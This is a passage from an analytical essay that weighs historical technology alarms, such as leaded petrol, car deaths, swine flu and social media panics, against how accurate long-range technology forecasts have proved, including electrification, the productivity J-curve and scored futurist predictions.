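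For 1976 to 2016, the researchers used blood tests of 11,616 children in a national survey. No such survey exists for earlier years, so they estimated blood levels back to 1940 from the relationship between those levels and sales of leaded petrol from 1976 to 1993. They then multiplied the number of people at each level by the IQ loss that other researchers had associated with it. Those researchers had combined studies of more than 1,300 children and found a difference of 6.7 IQ points between blood levels of 2.4 and 30 micrograms, with the steepest loss over the first 10 micrograms.

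The nine-digit total is much less certain than it looks, and McFarland and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They estimated, rather than measured, blood lead levels in the worst-affected group. The total also includes harm from lead in paint, pipes and other sources, although some later writers attribute all of it to petrol.

The largest uncertainty is whether lead caused the whole difference in IQ. Poorer children tend to be exposed to more lead and also do worse on tests for other reasons, and researchers can't be sure they have fully allowed for this. However, studies that use chance differences in how policies were applied, such as which homes got help with lead paint, also find that lead harms children. If the true effect were half as large, the loss would still exceed 400 million IQ points.

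A loss of 5.9 IQ points is hard to notice in one child, but if a generation's average falls from 100 to 94.1 and the spread stays the same, the share scoring below 70 rises from about 2.3 per cent to 5.4 per cent. Parents and teachers also had almost no unexposed children to compare with. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that a survey in 1976–80 found more than 5 micrograms per decilitre in the blood of 99.8 per cent of young American children.

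Officials dismissed the harm from leaded petrol, although experts had foreseen it. Henderson correctly predicted that leaded petrol would become nearly universal and that the poisoning would spread slowly and escape notice. He was mostly right about the form of the harm, but he described unrecognised lead poisoning in general and did not single out children's intelligence. He gave no number of victims and no date, so his prediction cannot be checked on either point.

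### Death in the streets

While the experts argued about exhaust, cars were killing people more obviously, in crashes. According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, many of them children.

Most city people then thought of the street as a place for walking and playing, and of the fast driver as an intruder. A 1923 cartoon in a St. Louis newspaper showed a motorist kneeling before a car's grille, offering it a bowl of dead children. Judges and juries usually sided with pedestrians. The median city speed limit in 1906 was 10 miles per hour. Such limits would have removed most of the point of owning a car, but authorities could hardly enforce them. Some campaigners therefore wanted every car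 to have a governor, a device that limits its top speed. In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs favoured governors and 161 opposed them.

In November 1923, Cincinnati voted on a law requiring speed governors on cars. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Norton argues that the industry learned from the scare that its main obstacle was the public's idea of what streets were for. To shift the blame to pedestrians, motoring groups promoted "jaywalker", a little-known insult for a country bumpkin who didn't know how to walk in a city. By 1930 the word was common, and most people accepted, willingly or not, that streets were mainly for cars.

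The campaigners had an easier task than Henderson because they were counting deaths that had already happened. But they were right that the deaths would continue if cars kept travelling fast in the streets. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes killed about 1.19 million people worldwide in 2021. At that rate, crashes kill about as many people every six months as bombing killed in Europe during the Second World War. They are the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29.

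Better roads, safer cars, seat belts and laws against drunk driving have helped to cut American road deaths per mile driven by more than 90 per cent since the 1920s. But Americans now drive so much more that the country still had about 40,000 road deaths in 2023, roughly twice the yearly average of the 1920s.

Public anger about car deaths faded much faster than the deaths declined. Norton told an interviewer, quoted in Legal History Blog (2012), that when a car kills a child now, people treat it as "a private loss" for the family to grieve. Familiarity explains part of this change, but the industry also worked to change opinion, most adults became drivers, and each trip grew safer. People still knew that cars killed a great many of their neighbours, even if they didn't regard this as an emergency. The League of Women Voters members who ranked nuclear power the greatest risk in 1979 put motor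 vehicles second.

### Suburbs and carbon dioxide

The campaigners of the 1920s paid much less attention to how cars would change where people lived. By 2000, half of all Americans lived in suburbs, and in many suburbs a person without a car can't easily get to work, school or a shop. Trams and railways had produced suburbs before the car, but people had to live within walking distance of a stop or station. Drivers could live almost anywhere with a road, so builders spread houses more thinly, and buses and trams then had too few passengers nearby to cover their costs.

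A few people foresaw that cities would spread. H.G. Wells predicted in *Anticipations* (1901) that by 2000 Londoners might be able to live across most of southern England. Norton notes that leading American planners wanted to use the car to disperse crowded cities. They regarded this as progress. Hardly anyone seems to have warned that people who couldn't drive would be stranded, or that everyone else would have little choice but to drive.

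Forecasters also missed the effect on the climate, although they had most of the science they needed. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth. He was thinking mainly of coal, and expected noticeable warming to take centuries and be pleasant. The world had very few cars then, but cars and vans now produce about a tenth of the carbon dioxide from the world's energy use, according to the International Energy Agency. Someone predicting this in 1910 would have had to combine Arrhenius's calculation with a forecast of more than a billion vehicles.

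The car therefore supports the claim that people underestimate long-run change, but not the claim that they overestimate immediate catastrophe, since the alarm about deaths was justified. Leaded petrol fits this pattern even less well. The people who raised the alarm saw the long-run harm, while the officials and companies who rejected it took the lack of immediate catastrophe in the streets as evidence of safety.

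### Alarms that people forgot

Both cases also suggest that collections of past panics often leave out alarms that proved right, because writers tend to classify them under public health or road safety instead. Only a systematic count of false alarms and missed harms could show how many such cases are missing.

People may even forget that there was an alarm. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers who went to court over leaded petrol in 1974 knew about the dispute of the 1920s. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, *The New York Times* called the law the first of its kind, although the paper had reported New York City's ban sixty years earlier.

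## What the cases share, and how often alarms have been false

The table below compares the seven cases by date, size, form of harm, disruption and the effect of action. Leaded petrol and the car have separate rows because people warned about different harms from each.

| Alarm | Date | Size | Form of harm | Disruption | Did action change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air attack on Britain | A year too early | About ten times too many deaths, and far too fast | Right about bombs, wrong about gas and mass panic, missed homelessness | Severe, mostly through lost homes | Yes, but the forecast would have been too high anyway |
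| Nuclear weapons | No war in 81 years, and slower spread than forecast | Two or three times too many nuclear powers by 1975 | Missed nuclear winter until 1982 | Some strategists foresaw deterrence early | Probably, through treaties and pressure on allies |
| Nuclear power | Mostly undated | Public guesses about deaths too high | Right about abandoned land, missed the harm from evacuation | Right near the worst accidents | Yes, but burning more coal killed people too |
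| Machines and unemployment | Right for some trades | Far too high nationally, about right for croppers and weavers | Pay and careers suffered more than total employment | Right for many older workers | Slightly |
| Recombinant DNA | No date | No number, and no known epidemic | Apparently wrong for weakened gut bacteria | Small | Probably not |
| Year 2000 bug | Exact | Much too high | Right about software, wrong about embedded chips | Brief and minor | Yes for large custom-built systems, doubtful for small organisations |
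| Leaded petrol | No date | No number, but very large harm | Mostly right | Right that nearly everyone would use it | Hardly, for about fifty years |
| Motor car | Deaths had already begun | Right that many more would follow | Right about crashes, missed suburbs and climate | Much greater than campaigners expected | Partly, through safer cars and roads |

The alarm about gut bacteria came closest to being wrong altogether. The other alarms were each right about something.

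### Recurring errors

Forecasters often extrapolated from a handful of events, as the Air Staff did from the raids of 1917–18 and the CIA did from India's nuclear test. This can mislead partly because people tend to notice extreme events. The Barcelona raids that impressed the Home Office in 1938 killed about four times as many people per ton of bombs as the average for the Spanish Civil War. A forecaster who starts from the worst example so far should expect the next one to be milder. A short run of harmless events can also mislead, as it did the officials who let leaded petrol back on sale.

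Weapons forecasters also tended to assume that a government able to build a weapon would build it, which is why their lists of future nuclear powers were so long. This error matters much less for pollution, because lead from exhaust gets into children's blood without anyone deciding to put it there.

Many forecasters assumed that people would not change their behavior as the harm grew. British planners did not adjust their casualty rate for people taking shelter or leaving, and early estimates of the cost of Year 2000 repairs did not account for the tools programmers would write. But people can adapt only to a harm they notice, and few noticed that lead was harming children.

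Both alarmists and sceptics paid more attention to deaths than to slow losses. Before the Blitz, British officials prepared for mass burials but hardly at all for homelessness, and at Fukushima the evacuation did more harm than the radiation. Forecasters have good reason to focus on deaths, which are easy to count and attract attention. But governments that prepare only for deaths may neglect a much larger number of survivors.

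### Where the cases disagree

The alarms did not always exaggerate the size of the harm. Forecasts that gave specific numbers, such as 600,000 dead or 20 nuclear powers, were mostly too high. But Henderson gave no number for leaded petrol, and the officials who dismissed him badly underestimated the harm. Planners of nuclear power overestimated long-run change, while critics of the car underestimated it.

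Expertise did not reliably help either. Experts exaggerated the danger of bombing and underestimated how often reactors would melt down, and Robert Kehoe, the leading specialist on lead, was wrong about its dangers for forty years. Understanding how the harm would occur seems to have mattered more. The chemists who warned about CFCs, the scientists who assessed Chernobyl in 1987 and the physiologist who warned about inhaled lead could trace a substance from its source to the harm. The Air Staff and the proliferation forecasters had to guess what governments or crowds would do, and their predictions were worse.

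That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few hand-picked cases, and other cases could easily suggest a different explanation. It also doesn't show how often alarms are false.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count false alarms concerns environmental and health regulation. It grew out of a dispute over the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments may act against a suspected danger before they have proof. Critics say the principle leads regulators to restrict many harmless things. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) searches for these mistaken restrictions.

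They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from four books, including one published by the American Council on Science and Health, a group that campaigns against what it sees as unfounded scares.

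A case counted as a *regulatory false positive* only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, the researchers looked first to international scientific bodies, then to national ones, and to individual studies only if neither had reviewed the subject.

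A later version of the study, by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in a European Environment Agency report in 2013. It lists all 88 cases, which divide as follows:

| Category | Cases | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
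| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic ignored another harm from the same source | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | High confidence that the suspected risk was absent | Saccharin |

The four remaining cases were saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Only the first two are technologies. In the other two cases, American officials prepared for a natural disease that did not return or returned in a milder form.

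### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Its timing also fitted several theories about when epidemics occur. According to one, major epidemics came every eleven years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Officials took this to mean that 1977 was a plausible date, although an exact cycle would have given 1979. According to another, deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Scientists also believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic.

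An adviser to the Center for Disease Control suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. On 24 March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and American tests on monkeys also suggested a mild disease, but the programme went ahead.

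About 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated when the government stopped the program in December. By then, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Swine flu did not appear anywhere in the world that winter.

This is unusually good evidence of a false alarm, because four-fifths of Americans and nearly everyone abroad had no protection and still did not catch the disease. But the decision to vaccinate was more reasonable than the outcome suggests. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have completely prevented a similar pandemic, spending $135 million on it would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above about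 3.5 per cent. If it could have prevented only half the cost, the threshold would have been about 7 per cent. This calculation leaves out the side effects and lawsuits, but it shows why it can be sensible for a government to act on alarms that usually prove false.

### Acid rain and the meaning of a real risk

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning fuel turn into acids in the air. In the 1990s two of the books on the researchers' list argued that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. The 1996 assessment from a ten-year research programme set up by Congress found no known damage to most forests, but clear damage to some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the mountains of the eastern United States. It warned that more forests might suffer if the pollution continued.

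Hansen and Tickner therefore count acid rain as a real risk and reject the claim that it was a false alarm. That is fair, but their classification doesn't account for the size of the risk. In the early 1980s a prominent German soil scientist predicted that the first large forests would die within five years. They did not, so he was badly wrong about both timing and scale. If the only test is whether a risk existed, the air-raid planners would also count as right, since German bombs did kill people in London.

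### Cox's criticism

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, they had treated cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, and had counted the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real. Cox argued that researchers using such criteria can classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why so few false positives remained.

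Some entries on the list support his view. It treats monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, as a real risk, although American regulators class it as generally safe. It does the same for homocysteine, a substance in the blood that some researchers blamed for heart disease. Large trials found that lowering homocysteine with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks.

Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue. In the 2013 version, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they still find only four false positives and remain confident that genuine false positives are rare. They suggest that some companies and think tanks deliberately describe real dangers as scares. The history of leaded petrol makes that easy to believe, but it can't show whether the alarm in any other case was false.

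Later evidence on the undecided cases has weakened some alarms and supported others. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that mobile phones were not linked to brain cancer. But in 2023 the organization's cancer agency classed PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans. Mad cow disease was also on the undecided list, and its human form has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than in the worst forecasts.

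### From four cases to a rate

Four out of 88 is about 5 per cent, but that counts only regulatory false positives, the false alarms that led regulators to act. An alarm can be false even if no regulator acts on it. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, for example, and it did harm by persuading parents to avoid the vaccine. Not all eleven unregulated alarms were false, however. One was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women before its maker stopped selling it.

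Counting every unregulated and undecided case as false would give 47 out of 88, or 53 per cent. The study is therefore consistent with a false-alarm rate of 5 to 53 per cent, or higher if Cox is right about the "real" cases. Critics had nominated all 88 as false alarms, so even a rate of 53 per cent suggests that people who compile such lists often dismiss dangers too quickly.

These percentages don't show how often alarms in general are false. Critics' favourite examples probably include more false alarms than a random sample would, but regulators usually want some evidence before they act, so a study of regulation leaves out many of the weakest alarms. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with *false negatives*, dangers that governments failed to act on. However, the agency chose most of the case studies in its two reports because they were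 false negatives, so comparing them with the results of a search for false positives cannot show which error is more common.

### Radio, television and social media

Fears about what children read, hear and watch follow a more regular pattern. In 2017 Amy Orben, a doctoral student in psychology at Oxford, was studying whether social media harmed young people when she found *Children's Reactions to Movie Horrors and Radio Crime* (Preston, 1941). Mary Preston, a San Francisco doctor, had questioned 200 children aged 6 to 16 and taken histories from their parents. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben felt she could replace "radio" with "social media" and publish the paper again.

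In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), named after the man in Greek myth who must roll the same boulder uphill for ever, Orben describes four stages:

1. A new technology takes up enough of children's time to worry adults, who link it to some problem already in the news.
2. Politicians come under pressure to respond. They ask scientists for evidence, and find a new technology easier to blame than their own policies or the voters.
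3. Scientists start again from the beginning, because they have no general theory that would let them apply what others learned about earlier media.
4. The evidence arrives too late to guide policy, and attention moves to the next technology.

Timing explains much of the failure. In *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, Orben said that research on social media funded in 2017 would be published in about 2020. By then people had built businesses and friendships around the technology, so governments could no longer easily change it. Researchers also have an incentive to find harm, because journals and newspapers are less interested in studies that find nothing. Orben would rather collect data on a new technology before anyone is worried about it.

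Her own analysis of social media found that technology use accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in young people's well-being. Jason Feifer, writing in Future, a venture capital firm's magazine, compares this with the effect of eating potatoes. But an average can hide a concentrated harm, as it did for the handloom weavers. Suppose one teenager in fifty loses nearly half a standard deviation of well-being, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the bottom third, and nobody else is affected. That would also account for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation.

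Researchers still disagree about the effects of social media. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025), which Orben co-wrote, finds the evidence inconclusive. Observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. In these trials, some participants usually give up social media for a short time, so the results can't easily show what happens to a teenager when all her friends spend years on it.

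Orben's cycle is therefore weaker evidence of false alarms than it first appears. If scientists lost interest in radio once television arrived, they may never have found out whether radio harmed children. People may also stop worrying about a technology just because they are used to it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) finds that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. Familiarity can correct a mistaken fear, but it can also make a real harm seem normal, as it did with road deaths.

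Orben has since put more of the blame on companies. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* in 2025 that technology firms leave safety research to underfunded outsiders, withhold data, and then cite the lack of evidence when governments propose rules. They want public registers of reported harms and a lower standard of proof for testing remedies. They would lower that standard further when a company obstructs research. These proposals are still milder than the rule Henderson wanted for leaded petrol in 1925.

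### Collections of past panics

The Pessimists Archive collects old warnings about technologies that people now take for granted. Feifer presented its podcast, and the episode *What Will We Fear Next* tells the story of Orben's discovery. Such collections show that many fears recur, but they cannot show how often fears are justified.

The reason is a selection effect. In Future, Feifer asks readers, "What did we once fear, that we now love?" Bicycles and novels fit that question, but leaded petrol and CFCs do not, because people stopped using them. Suppose that of 100 alarms, 60 were justified and 40 were false. A collection containing 30 of the false alarms and only 2 of the justified ones would be 94 per cent false alarms, although the true share is 40 per cent.

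Collections of past alarms also include fears that were partly right. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, lists the Luddites, the Year 2000 bug and an 1890 complaint about amateur photographers who took pictures of people without permission. The croppers among the Luddites did lose their trade, programmers did have to repair essential systems, and strangers can now film almost anyone in public. Magid also includes his own mistakes, and he too got the form of harm wrong. His 1994 guide to children's online safety concentrated on dangers that turned out to be rare and omitted others that proved more important, and his early work did not mention cyberbullying.

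### Doubtful railway quotations

Some of the most popular examples may never have happened. Many lists quote the Irish science writer Dionysius Lardner as saying that passengers on fast trains would be unable to breathe and would die of asphyxia. The quotation usually appears without a source, and it seems out of character for Lardner, who wrote extensively about steam engines and railways. According to biographers of the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, Lardner did make a narrower mistake about one steep tunnel. He calculated that a train whose brakes failed in the Box Tunnel would leave it at 120 miles per hour, and Brunel pointed out that Lardner had ignored friction and air resistance.

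According to a story German writers have often repeated, a Bavarian medical board warned in the 1830s that the speed of trains would cause a brain disease, even in people who only watched, and recommended high fences beside the track. Historians who looked for the board's report have not found it. Magid mentions a belief that trains drove passengers mad, again without a source. Victorian newspapers printed stories about passengers who became violent in closed compartments, but a few such stories do not show that most people believed them.

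Lists of railway fears seldom mention the sensible ones. In May 1842 a crowded train from Versailles to Paris derailed and caught fire, killing more than 50 people, many of whom could not escape because the railway had locked the carriage doors. The English clergyman Sydney Smith promptly campaigned against the Great Western Railway's practice of locking passengers in, and he was right about the danger.

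### The missing dataset

No representative dataset of past alarms about technology appears to have been published as of October 2026, though people arguing about AI were still asking for one in 2023. Allan Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) comes closest. It evaluates fears about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, many of which later research has settled, but it leaves out war, jobs and most of the history of computing.

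To build a better dataset, researchers would have to choose the technologies before looking at the alarms, for example by taking every invention that reached a tenth of American homes in the twentieth century. They would then search newspapers, official papers and scientific journals from each technology's early years, and record the predicted date, size and form of harm for each warning. Other researchers, who had not seen the warnings, would establish what harm had occurred. Technologies such as weapons, which never reach most homes, would need a separate list.

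A random sample of only 100 alarms would give a much narrower range than the 88 cases allow. If 30 of the 100 proved false, the true share would probably lie between about 21 and 40 per cent. Deciding what to count would be harder, because a hundred newspaper articles about one fear might be one alarm or a hundred. Researchers would also still have to judge what would have happened if nobody had acted.

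The people who want such a dataset also want it to record whether those who built a technology were among those who feared it. The cases here give little support for using this to judge how serious an alarm is. Molecular biologists raised the alarm about their own experiments, but the danger from gut bacteria was probably small. Outsiders were right about the dangers of leaded petrol, which Ethyl's managers and scientists defended for decades.

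## Whether long-run change is underestimated

Counts of false alarms can't show whether people underestimate long-run change, because the question is how much change a technology brings, harmful or not. The seven cases give mixed evidence on this, so separate evidence is needed.

To confirm Amara's law, researchers would have to show that forecasts overestimate change in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. For example, forecasters might expect 30 per cent of households to own a new device in five years and 50 per cent in thirty. If the true figures are 10 and 90 per cent, the first forecast was 20 points too high and the second was 40 points too low. Researchers would have to find the same pattern across many technologies, including ones that failed.

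People underestimated long-run change only if they expected less of it than occurred. Long-range forecasts may be less accurate than short-range ones because they overestimate change even more. And when a technology takes decades to have its full effect, people may have expected that effect and misjudged only the date.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Electrification is the standard example of a delayed transformation. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines. The 1899 figures come from a paper by the economic historian Paul David (1990) that compares the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator.

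Economists in the 1980s were puzzled that productivity grew slowly even as computers spread. American output per hour grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Robert Solow, who had sat on the automation commission of the 1960s, remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos.

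His explanation starts with the layout of the steam-powered factory, where one large engine turned long shafts and belts carried power from the shafts to every machine. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. Many of the first factories to use electricity kept this arrangement. In the "group drive" system, an electric motor turned a section of shafting that ran a group of machines, so the owner still needed the belts, the shafts and a building strong enough to hold them.

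The large gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how, without overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with machines placed in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

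Few owners would scrap a working factory to get these benefits. They also had to wait for cheap power, since the price of electricity fell substantially only from about 1914 to 1917. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that some owners may have struggled to imagine a factory designed around the new technology. Many firms built new plants in the 1920s, when investment was strong. The electric share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

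American manufacturing productivity then rose by 76 per cent between 1919 and 1929. For about thirty years before that, output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, a rate that raises productivity by less than 35 per cent in three decades. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries.

David and Wright think the surge came from the new electrified factories and a new labour market together. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer.

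This history explains why the effect came late, but it doesn't show that people underestimated it. According to David, farsighted engineers at the turn of the century already envisaged how electricity would transform factories, shops and homes. A slow start can still produce the errors that Amara's law predicts if people expect steady progress. Imagine someone in 1881 who expected electric motors to gain 1.5 percentage points of factory power every year:

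| Year | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 27% | under 5% |
| 1919 | 57% | just over 50% |
| 1929 | 72% | nearly 80% |

This forecaster overestimates the change for about forty years and then underestimates it. But someone who expected 3 points a year would have overestimated it throughout. Whether Amara's law holds therefore depends on both how much people expect at the start and how the technology spreads.

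### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that part of such a delay is a measurement error. A *general purpose technology*, such as electricity or computing, has uses across most of the economy. To benefit from one, firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and reorganise production. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly record its cost and not the asset it creates.

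Suppose 100 workers each make goods worth 1 unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the workplace around a new machine:

| Year | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Growth in measured output per worker | Growth in true output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | | |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 110 | 0 | +22% | +10% |

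Measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, roughly in a J shape. Official figures make the technology look useless at first and later overstate the improvement. Even the true gain of 10 per cent in the fourth year is partly a return on the 20 units of work invested earlier.

In a 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2017. They inferred the size of that investment largely from firms' stock market values. This is the weakest step, because a share price can also be high when a firm has little competition or investors are too optimistic.

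The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology for poor early productivity figures, but it doesn't guarantee that large gains will follow. In 1999 David and Wright saw signs that computers might soon bring faster productivity growth, as electricity had. The comparison helped predict an upturn, but not how long it would last. Growth in American output per hour rose to about 3 per cent a year between the mid-1990s and 2004, then fell back to about 1.5 per cent for the next fifteen years.

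### Old forecasts, scored

A more direct test is to check old predictions. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. The list included pocket phones and home computers, but also human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it rated about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, against less than half in other fields. Albright attributes this to the steady growth and falling cost of computing power, already under way in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

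Fye and colleagues (2013) scored hundreds of forecasts that gave a date for a technological event. They counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within a margin on either side of that date equal to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was therefore correct if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years were correct, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more were, even though their margin was wider.

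Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a pattern similar to Albright's.

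The standard was generous, however. A statement counted as true if any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, offered the system for sale or used it even experimentally. That is a reasonable way to judge whether engineers can build something, but the result provides little evidence of how much a weapon changed warfare, because one that a single army tried once scores as highly as one that changed how every army fights.

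For a fourth test, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose three science-fiction writers who were famous for their stories and not for their accuracy. He wanted to know whether anyone should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. Researchers at Arb Research searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports these totals for predictions at least thirty years ahead:

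| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, ignoring ambiguous | Correct, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books, and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Most of the predictions Arb scored had no date, so Arb usually assumed the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. A good score also has no natural benchmark, because whether getting half right is impressive depends on how surprising the predictions were. Arb therefore rated their difficulty. On the hardest ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky concludes that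 the overall record is "fine".

Karnofsky also describes two checks of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. About as many of the 2009 predictions were true as false, but among those for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky judges Kurzweil "too aggressive overall", and Kurzweil seems to have expected too much over both ten and twenty years. However, he is only one forecaster and a famously bold one.

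### From 86 per cent to 7 per cent

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among the rest, Patrick Dixon was the most accurate, at 10 per cent. Kurzweil scored 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Luu looked more briefly at pessimists and found them no more accurate.

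Part of the disagreement is about whose predictions to score. Professional futurists sell bold visions, and Luu thinks most of them had only a superficial understanding of their subjects. The people he found more accurate knew their field in detail. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of his 2004 predictions right, although most of them covered only the next five to ten years.

The scorers also differ in strictness. An admirer of Kurzweil had claimed that 86 per cent of a list of his predictions were correct, while Luu put the figure for the same list at 7 per cent. A prediction that computers will be woven into clothing might count as right if one shop sells such a jacket, or as wrong if hardly anyone wears one. Scorers can disagree even when they use the same scale. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model rescore one of Asimov's articles on Arb's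 three-point scale. Of the ten predictions in both Arb's set and the model's, seven got the same score. The model's scores were generally harsher, although Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

None of these percentages can settle whether people underestimate the long run, because a list of predicted inventions mostly reveals overestimates. The scorer marks an error when someone predicts undersea cities and nobody builds them, but has nothing to mark when nobody predicted an important invention. Kott and Perconti call the failure to count missed technologies a profound limitation of their own study and of the field.

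Forecast dates are a fairer test, because an event can come earlier or later than predicted. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This is evidence against a general bias in either direction, but they excluded forecasts for more than twenty years ahead as outliers, and those are the most relevant to long-run change.

### Technologies that disappeared

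People usually illustrate Amara's law with technologies that succeeded. The Digitopoly column on the law, for example, uses the commercial internet and digital music to explain the long run. Anyone who looks back at successful technologies will find early sceptics who expected too little of them. People who expected too much of technologies that failed are harder to find because few writers look for them.

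Since 1995 the research firm Gartner has published a yearly chart of new technologies, the "hype cycle", which plots a version of Amara's law as a curve. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people learn to use the technology. In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the charts from 2000 onwards. Of the more than 200 technologies on them, more than 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as Gartner's model implies.

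A technology that disappears from the chart may still be in use, since Gartner may have renamed it or decided that it is no longer new. But *The Economist*, which updated Mullany's data in 2024, also found that the full cycle was rare. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies pass from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. On those figures, someone who expects a technology in the trough to recover will be wrong more often than right.

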